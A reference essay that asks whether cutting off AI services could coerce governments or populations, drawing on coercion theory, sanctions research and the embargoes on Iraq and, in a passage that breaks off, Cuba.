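# Could withholding AI services coerce a whole population?

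## What makes a cutoff coercive

Governments, firms and households increasingly use AI that others run for part of their work. Because users reach these models over the internet, the company that operates a model can switch the service off, as can a government with legal power over that company. A cutoff, the deliberate withdrawal of a good or service that others rely on, is an old form of pressure. Athens, for example, closed off trade to its neighbour Megara in 432 BCE. The newer worry is that whole societies may come to depend on AI so heavily that whoever controls it could make them obey by threatening to take it away.

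In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe an actor that controls "indispensable AI infrastructure" on which governments, industries and critical systems depend. The infrastructure might be compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), the models themselves, or services built on them. Such an actor, they write, may use its position to "dictate terms, resist governance", and steer economic and political outcomes to benefit a narrow group. In their account, dependence could also make such an order permanent, either because a society can no longer function without advanced AI or because the alternatives have disappeared.

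Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* applies the worry to relations between states, defining AI coercion as the use or withholding of AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation. It argues that the danger is greater than that of depending on foreign oil. Many countries sell oil, but only a handful of companies can extend or withdraw access to advanced AI, and their home governments may force them to serve foreign policy. The article concludes that "the mere fact of dependence creates leverage." That conclusion is too quick, because dependence determines how much a cutoff hurts, and a population can be badly hurt without complying.

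### Harm, threats and demands

Coercion means getting someone to do what they would otherwise refuse, by threatening or inflicting a loss that they can avoid or end by complying. In a cutoff, the sender withholds the service, the target is the party it wants to influence, and the demand is what the target must do to end the cutoff. If there is no demand, or if nothing the target does would restore the service, the cutoff harms the target without coercing it. The economist Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force overcomes an opponent's strength and needs no cooperation, while the power to hurt works through the opponent's own choice, so the opponent must expect the pain and be able to avoid it by giving in.

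Many cutoffs were never coercive in this sense. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, separates measures that stigmatise a government from those that weaken it and those that try to change its policy. American export controls on advanced chips were meant to weaken China by containing its technology, whatever its government did. These purposes can conflict, because a sender that has already withdrawn everything has nothing left to threaten with. Fishman argues that the United States would best deter an invasion of Taiwan by letting China's reliance on American technology grow and keeping the threat of a cutoff in reserve, whereas cutting the technology off now would make an invasion less likely to succeed.

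Threatening a cutoff is different from carrying one out. Schelling held that successful threats are the ones nobody has to carry out. An actual cutoff usually means that the threat failed, though it may also show that the sender is serious and that worse will follow. This skews the historical record. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, notes that in earlier decades large countries often got their way just by threatening sanctions, so the cases in which sanctions were imposed were the hardest ones.

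The kind of demand also matters. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting something, from "compellence", which aims to make someone act. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and the target complies by doing nothing. Compellence needs a deadline, and it raises awkward questions about how far the target must go and how much it must do. Stead and Hobbs's phrase covers both. A company that resists governance by warning that it will leave a country if parliament passes a certain law is practising deterrence, and legislators can let the bill die without admitting why. A company that dictates terms has to get parliament to pass something publicly by a deadline. At the same level of dependence, a company should therefore find it easier to deter a law than to compel one.

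### From hardship to compliance

If the sender does act and people suffer, their suffering doesn't by itself put pressure on their government. Schelling's example is London in 1940. Londoners experienced the German bombs as pure violence, which might cause panic, while Churchill and his ministers saw them as a cause of inefficiency because they disrupted transport and made people late for work. Fear of a few casualties was not going to decide Churchill's policy. An AI cutoff could look just as different to hospital patients and cabinet ministers.

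In the simplest case, the leaders themselves give way because they judge the loss too great. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle held the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. Schelling reports that the French were absolutely dependent on those supplies and that the message worked. Almost everything favoured the sender. De Gaulle could decide for the French, the demand concerned what they called a "minor frontier adjustment", both sides could see when the troops had gone, and the cutoff affected an army rather than a civilian population. Without those advantages, this route is doubtful, especially where leaders feel little of the loss themselves or expect to lose office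 if they give way.

Even if leaders are willing to hold out, the public may not be. During the American siege of Vera Cruz in 1847, foreign consuls asked General Winfield Scott for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. He refused, hoping that pressure from inside the city would hasten its surrender. For hardship to work this way, people have to blame their own leaders for refusing the demand more than they blame the sender for making it. They also have to be able to act together, and their leaders have to fear them. But people may well blame the sender more. Iacoviello observes that broad sanctions can strengthen authoritarian governments, which blame foreigners for domestic hardship. When the League of Nations sanctioned Italy over its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935, Mussolini's government asked citizens to hand over their gold wedding rings to build up the national reserves.

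A sender might also bypass the government and deal with people one at a time. Schelling mentions the "come-along" hold, a grip that hurts only while the prisoner refuses to walk. An AI provider that controls access by account could restore service to one person and refuse it to the next, and it could ask each for something small, such as consent to new terms, personal data or silence on some subject. One user's refusal barely hurts the provider, while the user loses the whole service. That imbalance is the best reason to take seriously the idea of coercing a population. But it disappears if users refuse together, and it shrinks if they can share accounts or move to another model. It also doesn't help with demands that no individual can meet, such as repealing a law.

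### Dependence, substitutes and chokepoints

The size of the loss depends on the economic relation between the two sides. The classic treatment is the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). As Akimitsu (2026) summarizes it in *Artificial Intelligence*, Hirschman's founding idea was that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit the dependence it has created. This power comes from asymmetry. If trade between two countries amounts to 1% of the larger one's output and 20% of the smaller one's, an interruption is a crisis for the smaller country but only a nuisance to the larger. A country's size alone is a poor predictor of this power. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions on trade data and found that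 China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than its economic weight would suggest.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish two aspects of dependence, sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is the harm a country suffers from a shock before it changes its policies in response, and vulnerability is the harm that persists after it has changed them. Two countries that import the same share of their oil may suffer equally in the first week of an embargo, but the one with idle wells at home is much less vulnerable. Sensitivity is close to dependence depth, which is how much of the target's activity stops or worsens when the service is withdrawn, before any replacement is found. Vulnerability also depends on substitutes, meaning anything that restores part of the lost function, whether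 another supplier, an older method, a stockpile or a way around the block.

A country can supply most of a product without controlling a chokepoint, a stage of supply that so few parties control that they can deny it to others. In January 2020 the United States bought roughly three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and domestic producers met less than a tenth of demand. When China curbed exports as the pandemic spread, American shops ran out. Within a year, Fishman recounts, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. He concludes that masks were never a chokepoint. Fishman sets three tests for a chokepoint: one country or a group of close allies has a near-monopoly, there is no substitute in the short term, and a cutoff can hurt the target much more than the sender.

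Chokepoints often arise without anyone planning them. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, attribute them to the way networks grow. A newcomer tends to connect to the members that already have the most connections, and a service that becomes more valuable with each user attracts still more users. Over time most traffic passes through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the organisation that carries payment messages between banks. A bank that dislikes the hub can do little, because leaving makes sense only if many others leave at the same time. A state with authority over a hub can read what flows through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as a condition in which an actor's network position gives it a bargaining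 advantage.

As well as a hub, the state needs domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies could both monitor financial messaging and exclude others from it. Washington could make internet companies hand over information, but it lacked institutions through which to demand that they cut other states off. It has since found a legal instrument for AI models. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes how Washington used export controls to withdraw two models in June 2026. Farrell writes in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States must now defend its interests against other powers that have their own chokepoints.

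The price of an input is a bad measure of how much its loss would hurt. Akimitsu shows that when an input makes up a small share of a product's cost, a rise in its price barely changes that cost. But if the input vanishes, production stops. A hospital might find it ruinous to lose an AI service it pays very little for, yet be able to replace an expensive one within a week.

### When yielding pays

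These considerations fit into a single inequality. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, and not a published model. The target yields if

p × L > D + F

where L is the loss still to come after substitution, p is the chance that yielding ends the cutoff, D is the cost of meeting the demand, and F is the cost of inviting further demands. A target that refuses bears L. A target that yields pays D and F, and it still bears L with probability 1 − p, since the sender may keep the service off anyway. Yielding is therefore cheaper when D + F + (1 − p) × L is less than L, which rearranges to the inequality above. Resolve, the loss that a target will bear rather than meet the demand, comes out as (D + F) ÷ p.

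Suppose an economy produces 100 a week, 30% of its output relies on an AI service, and at first it cannot replace 80% of that portion. A cutoff then loses it 24 in the first week, whether or not it finds more substitutes later. If the irreplaceable share halves every four weeks, as people find other suppliers and return to older methods, the losses over a year add up to about 151. If the share never shrinks, they come to 52 × 24, or 1,248. Suppose also that yielding has an even chance of ending the cutoff (p = 0.5) and that the target does not fear further demands (F = 0). The largest demand worth meeting then costs 624, or 12% of a year's output, if the share never shrinks, but only about 75, or less than 1.5%, if it halves every four weeks.

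Delay widens the difference. The table keeps the same assumptions and the same one-year horizon.

| Weeks since the cutoff began | Loss still to come, share halving every four weeks | Largest demand worth meeting | Loss still to come, share constant | Largest demand worth meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 151 | 75 | 1,248 | 624 |
| 4 | 75 | 38 | 1,152 | 576 |
| 8 | 38 | 19 | 1,056 | 528 |
| 12 | 19 | 9 | 960 | 480 |

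Losses already suffered do not count in a target's decision whether to yield, because yielding cannot recover them. After twelve weeks, the adaptable target has suffered most of the damage and has little reason to give in.

Schelling thought slowness was an advantage of this sort of pressure. He wrote that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force. Instead, they turn off the water and electricity and let the discomfort accumulate, which avoids provoking a violent response. His reasoning holds when the target cannot replace what was cut off, as a tenant cannot install another water main, or when losses grow with time, as when a stockpile runs down. It fails when the target adapts faster than the discomfort builds up, which is why Fishman advises against raising economic pressure step by step.

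The terms p and F together express assurance, the target's reason to believe that complying will end the cutoff and not invite new demands. Every threat needs an assurance. A soldier who says "one more step and I shoot" is also promising not to shoot if the other man stops. Schelling found such promises harder to make credible when the demand is for action, because someone who retreats a mile under threat has to trust that there will be no demand for a second mile. In the example, an F of 50 cuts the adaptable target's ceiling from 75 to 25, and the other's from 624 to 574. But F is unlikely to be equal for both. A target with no substitutes remains exposed after it gives in, so the most dependent target also has the most reason to fear further demands. If p is close to zero, dependence hardly matters. Iacoviello writes that targets put their effort into adaptation and evasion when they expect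 sanctions to last whatever they do.

American AI companies may be unable to give this assurance. Chavez notes that a sanctions order overrides any contract, so only the US government can promise to keep a service running, and one administration can revoke what another has promised. His closest example of a stronger commitment is the satellite navigation system GPS. Until 2000 Washington deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and seven years after ending that practice it promised that new satellites would not even be capable of it. Few promises are as convincing as giving up the ability to carry out a threat, but a government that still wants to use the threat can hardly do that.

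### What the sender must bear

Before a cutoff begins, the target has to judge whether the sender would go through with it. If the target puts the chance at one in four, its expected loss from refusing falls to a quarter, and the largest demands worth meeting drop from 624 to 156 and from 75 to about 19. That judgement depends largely on how much the sender itself would lose. The Trump administration exempted the great majority of Canadian goods from a 25% tariff, even though Canada's dependence on the United States ought to make it easy to coerce. Canada sends more than three-quarters of its exports there and cannot quickly redirect them. But the tariff would have cost Americans about $700 per household, according to an estimate that Fishman cites. By December 2025 the effective tariff rate on Canada was 3.1%, the lowest among America's main trading partners.

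Fishman infers that a usable chokepoint must hurt the target far more than the sender. This is a sensible rule of thumb but not a logical requirement, and *Credible Commitments*, a text on threats and promises, sets out to disprove it. Suppose the sender would lose 40 from a cutoff and the target 30, while the demand is worth 100 to the sender and the target would lose only 10 by meeting it. With p at 0.5 and F at zero, the target does better to yield, since its expected loss from refusing is 15. The sender has good reason to act even though a cutoff would hurt it more than the target, because each side compares its own loss with its own stake in the demand. Some loss to the sender may even help, because any bluffer can make a threat that would involve no loss.

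How long the sender can keep up a cutoff matters more than which side it hurts more on any one day. Schelling noted that whoever starts a compellent action has to be able to tolerate it until it works. If the target in the example expects the sender to give up after eight weeks, then L is at most 8 × 24, or 192, even with no further substitutes, and the largest demand worth meeting falls from 624 to 96. A private AI company that shut out a whole country would lose that country's revenue from the first day. A government that ordered the company to do it could probably hold out longer, because the company would bear most of the cost.

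A sender can also lose leverage over time, even if it never imposes a cutoff, because other countries prepare for one. After the United States restricted Russian firms' access to parts of its financial system in 2014, China, which was not the target, responded by launching a payment system for its own currency the following year. Fishman puts its membership at roughly 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries. The system does not rival the dollar, but he thinks Beijing does not need it to, because it serves as insurance and is ready to expand if a cutoff comes.

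## How often sanctions have changed a government's conduct

Economic sanctions are the best-documented kind of cutoff. Governments have imposed them hundreds of times since the First World War, and several research teams have recorded what each government wanted from its sanctions and what it got. Their estimates of how often sanctions work range from about one case in twenty to more than half. Much of that range comes from disagreement over which cases to include and what counts as success.

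### Scoring a success

The economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott began the first large survey in 1982, when the conventional wisdom was that sanctions never work. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, relying heavily on the judgements of scholars who had studied the case. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. South Africa scored 4 for the end of apartheid and 3 for the contribution of sanctions, a product of 12. Haiti also scored 4 for its outcome, because the military ruler Raoul Cédras lost power. But the sanctions had driven desperate migrants towards the United States, so their contribution scored 1, and the product of 4 counted as a failure.

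A case can pass with a score of 9 even if the sender achieved only part of its goal and sanctions were one of several causes. But a case scores 8 and fails if the sender got everything it wanted with little help from its sanctions.

The second edition of the survey, published in 1990, found 40 successes in 115 cases, or about a third. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) extended the list to 174 cases begun between 1914 and 2000. It split some cases by target, goal or phase, which gave 204 observations. Sanctions succeeded in 34% of these, but the rate varied with the goal.

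| Sender's goal | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy, such as freeing a political prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Another major change, such as giving up territory | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

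Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was small and less than a third of the time when it was large, as one would expect if targets compare what they would lose by complying with what they would lose by holding out. Some rows don't concern coercion, because sanctions can weaken an army or help bring down a government without the target ever complying.

### Pape's recount

The political scientist Robert Pape made a similar objection in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and re-examined the 40 cases listed as successes in the second edition. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and if there was no more credible explanation for the concession. He judged that five of the 40 met these conditions.

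He argued that force had settled 18 of the others. Six of those targets lost a war, seven gave way to a military threat, and five governments fell in coups that a foreign power had sponsored. The princely state of Hyderabad, for instance, was on the list as a success for Indian sanctions, although the Indian army had conquered it in four days. Pape found no meaningful concession in eight more cases. He set aside six others as commercial disputes, mostly over compensation for seized property, and judged another three indeterminate. The five successes are a little over 4% of the 115 cases and 6% of the 85 that Pape accepted as genuine sanctions.

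The five remaining cases mostly concerned small matters. The Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, Canada decided in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and El Salvador agreed not to free three men convicted of murdering Americans. South Korea gave up a plan to buy a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant, though Pape thought the reasons were unclear. The most substantial case was Nepal, which had bought anti-aircraft guns from China. India partly closed the border in 1989, and thirteen months later Nepal's king surrendered power to a government that agreed to consult India on defence. Even in this case, Pape thought the quarrel with India was secondary to a domestic struggle over democracy.

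Some of Pape's judgments are open to dispute. Britain and the United Nations imposed sanctions on Rhodesia's white minority government from 1965, and white rule ended in 1979. Pape credits the guerrillas, who gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid in the mid-1970s, and he argues that sanctions had little economic effect in the first ten years. Yet he also reproduces an estimate by Hufbauer's team that sanctions cost Rhodesia 13% of its national output, one of the largest losses in their data. If that loss left the government less able to fight, sanctions may have hastened the end of white rule, though Pape would call this economic warfare rather than coercion.

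The Suez crisis of 1956 is harder to settle, because Britain and France faced American economic pressure and a Soviet nuclear threat at almost the same time. Hufbauer's team counted their withdrawal as a success for the American pressure. In such cases, Pape looks at what the decision-makers said at the time, and he cites evidence that British prime minister Anthony Eden mainly feared a general nuclear war.

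Elliott replied that Pape had mistaken the purpose of the survey. According to the journal's summary of the exchange in Pape (1998), *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, she argued that the team had asked whether and how sanctions contributed to an outcome, whereas Pape had asked whether they caused it. Pape stood by his findings. The success rate depends heavily on the standard used. In the third edition, senders at least partly achieved their goals in 54% of observations, but only 34% also involved a substantial contribution from sanctions. Pape's requirement that no other explanation be more credible left about 5% of the earlier set.

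Pape's question is the more useful one for a sender that can only withhold its service, such as an AI company, which has no army to back up its threat. But he is too strict here in excluding commercial disputes, because a company or government might well withhold a service to win payment or a change in regulation. Including them makes little difference, since by Pape's count it raises the number of successes only to nine.

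### What official statements record

The Global Sanctions Data Base is a newer and much larger collection. Its fourth release contains 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). A case usually corresponds to a distinct official document, such as an American executive order, so one long dispute can produce several cases. The compilers assign each case one or more of nine goals and give each goal one of five outcomes: total success, partial success, negotiated settlement, failure or still in force.

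*Economic Sanctions*, a review of the evidence by Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), reports the outcomes of sanctions by goal. These outcomes come from public documents and the sender's own announcements. The most common goal is the defence of human rights, which senders cited in 455 cases. About 40% of those cases ended in total or partial success, 5% in a settlement and 15% in failure, and 40% were still in force. About two-thirds of the cases that had ended were therefore total or partial successes. That share is probably too favourable, because stubborn targets are likely to be over-represented among the unfinished cases. The 95 attempts to destabilise a regime often failed.

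A government that lifts sanctions has a reason to say that they worked. Felbermayr and colleagues themselves urge caution about such declarations when they come after many years, because the sender's aims and constraints may have changed. They also cite a study by Caetano and others, which used the same database to separate sanctions that ended because the target complied from those that ended because the sender gave up. It found that senders were more likely to give up when their goal was human rights. Both findings can be true, but together they make the 40% figure seem less reliable.

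It is also hard to tell from the official label how much the sender was asking for. In this database, sanctions meant to change a specific policy fail more often than those with any other goal unrelated to security. Hufbauer's team sorted demands by how much they threatened the target and found that modest policy changes were the easiest to win. The two results don't contradict each other, because a "specific policy" can be anything from a customs rule to a nuclear programme.

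### Threats that nobody had to carry out

All these counts consist almost entirely of imposed sanctions, which tend to be the hardest cases. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that the counts therefore miss most of the successes, because a target that would rather concede than endure sanctions does best to concede before they are imposed.

Counting only the sanctions that were imposed can greatly understate how often sanctions and threats of them work. Suppose a sender threatens 100 governments, 50 of which would rather meet its demand than live under sanctions. Forty of those 50 give in at once. The other ten hold out in case the sender is bluffing, and the remaining 50 governments will never yield. The sender imposes sanctions on all 60 that held out, and the ten then concede. The success rate among imposed sanctions is 17% (10 of 60), although the sender got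 its way with half of the governments it threatened.

If both sides knew each other's intentions and could divide the issue however they liked, the sender would never need to impose sanctions, because either it would make no threat or the target would concede. Drezner's survey of the theory gives three reasons why senders impose them anyway. One side may misjudge the other's resolve, the target may be unable to meet the demand in part, or the two sides may not trust each other to keep a bargain. Another form of this distrust arises when the two expect further conflict, because each fears that a concession now will weaken it later.

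Evidence for the argument is hard to collect because both governments often prefer to keep a successful threat secret. Drezner found that only five of the 116 cases in the second edition of Hufbauer's survey ended at the threat stage, and Hufbauer's team had scored four of those five as complete successes. He therefore turned to disputes in which the United States threatened sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules, where threats are usually public. A significant number of these disputes ended before any sanctions began, and those produced significantly larger concessions than the ones in which sanctions followed.

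Governments may give way more easily over fishing nets than over territory. Drezner concedes that territorial disputes involve higher stakes, but points out that most of the cases in Hufbauer's survey also involved modest demands, and that asking a country to rewrite its domestic law is a political demand whatever the subject. Broader data support him. Felbermayr and colleagues report that targets changed their policies in more than half the cases in a dataset designed to include threats as well as imposed sanctions. That count may be too high or too low, because it omits private threats that worked and private threats that the sender quietly dropped. It also omits governments that avoided the forbidden action because they expected sanctions.

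For the same reason, a sender may go ahead with sanctions that it expects to fail. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that carrying out a threat against a stubborn target keeps later threats credible, and that the cost to the sender is usually small and short-lived. Baldwin argues in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that whether to use sanctions is a separate question from whether they work, and depends on their cost and the alternatives.

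### Which conditions hold up

Researchers have proposed many conditions for sanctions to succeed, but few have proved reliable. Felbermayr and colleagues cite a 2013 sensitivity analysis by Bapat and others, who found that the results depended heavily on how the statistical model was set up. The cost to the target is among the more reliable factors. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, an article on American aid and sanctions threats, reports that Bapat's team found threats of severe costs far more effective than other threats.

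Hufbauer and colleagues reached a similar result for a set of sanctions that were mostly imposed rather than only threatened. Excluding Iraq, an extreme case, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of national output, compared with 1.6% for failed ones. Higher costs were linked to success in every version of their statistical analysis, whether they measured the outcome alone, the contribution of sanctions, or the two combined.

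Pape found no relationship between the target's economic loss and the success of sanctions. Only eight of his 85 cases cost the target at least 4.6% of its output, and just one of these, Nepal, was a clear success. He counted another, South Africa's pressure on Lesotho, as indeterminate because military raids accompanied the economic blockade. But the whole set had so few successes that his test could easily have missed a real effect. A greater loss probably improves the sender's chances without making success likely.

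The size of the demand also matters, though the statistical support for this is weaker than the table suggests. In the analysis by Hufbauer and colleagues, a modest goal clearly predicted success on the combined score, but it did not predict the outcome alone, meaning whether the sender got what it wanted. The advantage of small demands therefore depends partly on the team's judgement that sanctions deserved the credit.

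The evidence on international backing is the most mixed of the three. Felbermayr and colleagues report that sanctions by several countries do more economic damage than those by one, and they list joint action among the influences on success. Hufbauer and colleagues found no significant effect of cooperation once they controlled for other factors. One likely reason is that senders recruit partners mainly for their most ambitious demands, which are the hardest to win. Partners would help a cutoff of AI services by blocking access to substitutes, so a sender that already controls every substitute may not need them.

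Relations between the two sides also seem to matter. In the third edition, sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases between friendly countries and 19% between antagonists. Friendly countries usually trade more with each other, and they worry less that a concession will lead to further demands. Sanctions also succeeded more often against democracies (47% of cases) than against autocracies (28%). If these patterns hold for AI, a government that controls the leading models may have more leverage over its allies than over its rivals.

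### Suffering without compliance

Even extreme suffering does not always make a government comply. Nigeria's blockade of the breakaway state of Biafra starved two million people, according to Pape, yet Biafra held out until 200,000 troops overran its last strongholds. In Rhodesia, black incomes fell under sanctions while white living standards rose. Iraq lost nearly half its output for more than five years without giving in. In each case, the people who suffered most had little say in whether to yield.

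Pape thinks nationalism usually keeps public hardship from turning into pressure on leaders, even in weak and divided states. Leaders can also shift the burden of sanctions onto their opponents and onto groups without political power.

Sanctions tend to work less well the longer they last. In the eight cases that Pape classed as successful or indeterminate, the target conceded after an average of 14 months, while the 18 cases decided by force lasted 30 months on average. He infers that sanctions work fairly quickly if they work at all. As examples of how targets adjust, Felbermayr and colleagues report that Iran's output in some farming sectors rose by as much as 30% under trade sanctions, and that China and India's combined share of Russia's crude oil exports rose from 26% in 2021 to about 75% in early 2023. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's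 trade with the countries that imposed them by only about 24%, relative to its trade with other countries.

The target in these datasets is nearly always a government, and the researchers record what that government did or what the sender announced about it. They do not measure whether a population obeyed, so the outcome codes would not show it if millions of people had individually accepted a foreign power's terms to get a service back. The senders are states and international organisations, so the datasets also leave out companies that cut off customers on their own initiative.

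The losses are also mostly small. Felbermayr and colleagues found that about 80% of the sanctions in force in 2023 did not restrict trade directly, and that since 2003 complete trade embargoes have affected fewer than one in a thousand pairs of countries. Even where sanctions succeeded, the average loss was 3.3% of output, which is a poor guide to what people would do if they lost something they needed for most of their daily activity.

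## Two near-total embargoes: Iraq in the 1990s and Cuba in 2026

Two embargoes have disrupted daily life much more than most sanctions do. From 1990 to 2003 the United Nations cut Iraq off from most normal trade, and since January 2026 the United States has kept nearly all imported oil out of Cuba. Supporters of the embargo on Iraq expected hardship to cause discontent, which would force the rulers to change their policy. Hardship and discontent followed in both countries, but popular pressure has not made either country's rulers give in.

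### Iraq under the UN embargo

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Within days the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, exempting medical supplies and, in some circumstances, food. Few countries have been easier to cut off, because oil earned 95% of Iraq's foreign exchange. The country also bought roughly 70% of its food abroad, according to Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*. After a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in early 1991, the Council kept the embargo but now demanded that Iraq give up its weapons of mass destruction.

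Iraq's national product per head fell from around $3,500 to under $700, according to MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000). The embargo did not cause all of this fall. Six weeks of bombing in 1991 had wrecked much of the water, power and sewage systems. Real output per head had also dropped by 57% between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran, according to *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*. The same article cites an Iraqi health ministry estimate that funds for health shrank by 90% during the 1990s.

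Saddam Hussein's government introduced household rationing soon after the embargo began. Dyson and Cetorelli think the rations probably reduced the harm. The rations also made the state the source of a family's food. A family that lives on rations has much more to lose by quarrelling with an official than one that can buy bread with its wages. The embargo therefore left Iraqis more dependent on the government they were supposed to turn against.

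In April 1995 the Security Council offered to let Iraq sell oil and spend the proceeds on food and medicine through the Oil-for-Food Programme. Negotiations with Baghdad went slowly, and supplies did not greatly improve until March 1998, according to an observer quoted by Dyson and Cetorelli. Baghdad would have moved faster if its people's hunger had put pressure on it. Outside the Kurdish north, the government distributed the goods itself, so the programme enlarged the ration without weakening the state's control over it. Dobbins (2004), in *'Oil for Food' Worked*, credits the programme with feeding Iraqis and with keeping Saddam from rebuilding his military threat to the region. Both results served containment, but feeding Iraqis worked against coercion because it removed the hardship that was supposed to move their rulers.

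### The dispute over child deaths

For years, people usually measured the embargo's effect on Iraqis by how many children it had killed, but the most widely cited evidence turned out to be false.

Researchers who ran the first national survey in late 1991 estimated that deaths of children under five had risen from about 43 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 128 in the first eight months of 1991, a period that also included a war, two uprisings and mass flight. In 1995, researchers ran a small survey in Baghdad with fieldworkers from the Iraqi government and suggested that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. When interviewers returned to the same women with foreign supervisors, they could not confirm many of the deaths.

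The best-known figures come from a much larger survey of 24,000 households in the centre and south of Iraq, which UNICEF, the UN children's agency, ran in 1999. The government again supplied the interviewers. Analysts calculated from the survey that the death rate had risen from 56 per 1,000 in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. UNICEF's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the progress of the 1980s had continued. That total includes children whom further progress would have saved, as well as any whom worsening conditions killed. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* contrasts other researchers' estimates of 380,000 to 480,000 deaths for 1991–98 and no more than 68,000 for 1991–96.

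In three more national surveys after the 2003 invasion, Iraqi women gave full histories of their children's births and deaths. None shows a huge rise in child deaths after 1990. In all three, the child death rate for 1995–2000 was around 40 per 1,000, less than a third of the figure from the 1999 survey. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 data, either during the interviews or when clerks entered the results, to get the sanctions lifted.

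*The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the advocacy group GICJ, rejects this and recalls that Iraqis held funeral processions for children almost daily. A better objection is that women tend to leave out some deaths when they look back over many years. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected this and sent interviewers back to every household, but the new answers were still surprisingly low. Three surveys that agree are more convincing than one whose fieldworkers answered to Saddam, and the huge rise in child deaths reported in the 1999 survey almost certainly did not happen.

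The embargo may still have done harm. Dyson and Cetorelli call sanctions "a very small part" of the disasters that Saddam brought on Iraq, but their figures can't support so broad a claim. Iraq progressed much more slowly than neighbouring countries, and by 2010–15 its child death rate was about twice theirs. *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality*, which covers many countries, finds that sanctions damage health about as much as armed conflict does.

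Saddam's government used the forgery to exaggerate its people's suffering because reports of dying children put pressure on the countries that maintained the embargo. Concern about Iraqis' suffering had already helped to produce Oil-for-Food, so the hardship changed the policy of the countries imposing the embargo rather than Saddam's.

### What the embargo won from Baghdad

Lopez and Cortright (2004) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the sanctions had worked. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Iraqi sanctions worked, Kroc scholars report in Foreign Affairs*, they credited the sanctions with getting Iraq to accept weapons inspections and give ground in its border dispute with Kuwait. They also credited them with preventing Iraq from rebuilding its defences or importing what it needed for weapons of mass destruction. The first two results were concessions, although Iraq made them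 after losing a war. The others came from keeping Iraq short of money and parts, which required no decision from Saddam. American forces found no weapons of mass destruction when they searched Iraq after the invasion, which confirmed that this containment had been effective.

The embargo did not bring Saddam down, even though many Iraqis opposed him. In 1991, just after the defeat in Kuwait, Shiites in the south and Kurds in the north rose against him. His army crushed the southern revolt, but the Kurds did well enough that he withdrew his troops from three northern provinces the following year. No later uprising removed him in more than a decade of sanctions, and he stayed in power until an invasion overthrew him.

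Saddam also had little reason to think that compliance would end the embargo. Cortright and Lopez (1999), in *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq*, point out that the ceasefire resolution set eight criteria for lifting the embargo, and argue that Iraq had met enough of its obligations for the Council to suspend it. But in a March 1997 speech, the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

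### How Washington cut off Cuba's oil

According to MERIP, embargoes harm public health most when many countries take part, when they cover nearly everything, when the target depends heavily on imports, and when they start suddenly and coincide with other crises. The UN embargo on Iraq met all these conditions. The oil blockade of Cuba has no UN backing and covers fewer goods, but Washington has partly made up for this by threatening Cuba's suppliers.

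Cuba needs roughly 100,000 barrels of oil a day and produces about two-fifths of that. Most of the rest came from Venezuela and Mexico. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the Trump administration then stopped the Venezuelan shipments. That left Mexico as the largest supplier (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 29 January Trump signed an executive order, *Addressing Threats to the United States by the Government of Cuba* (Federal Register, 2026), that let him put an extra tariff on goods from any country that provided oil to Cuba, directly or through intermediaries. Singh and Sherwood (2026) reported in *Trump Threatens Tariffs On Nations Supplying Cuba With Oil* that he specified no rates and singled out no country.

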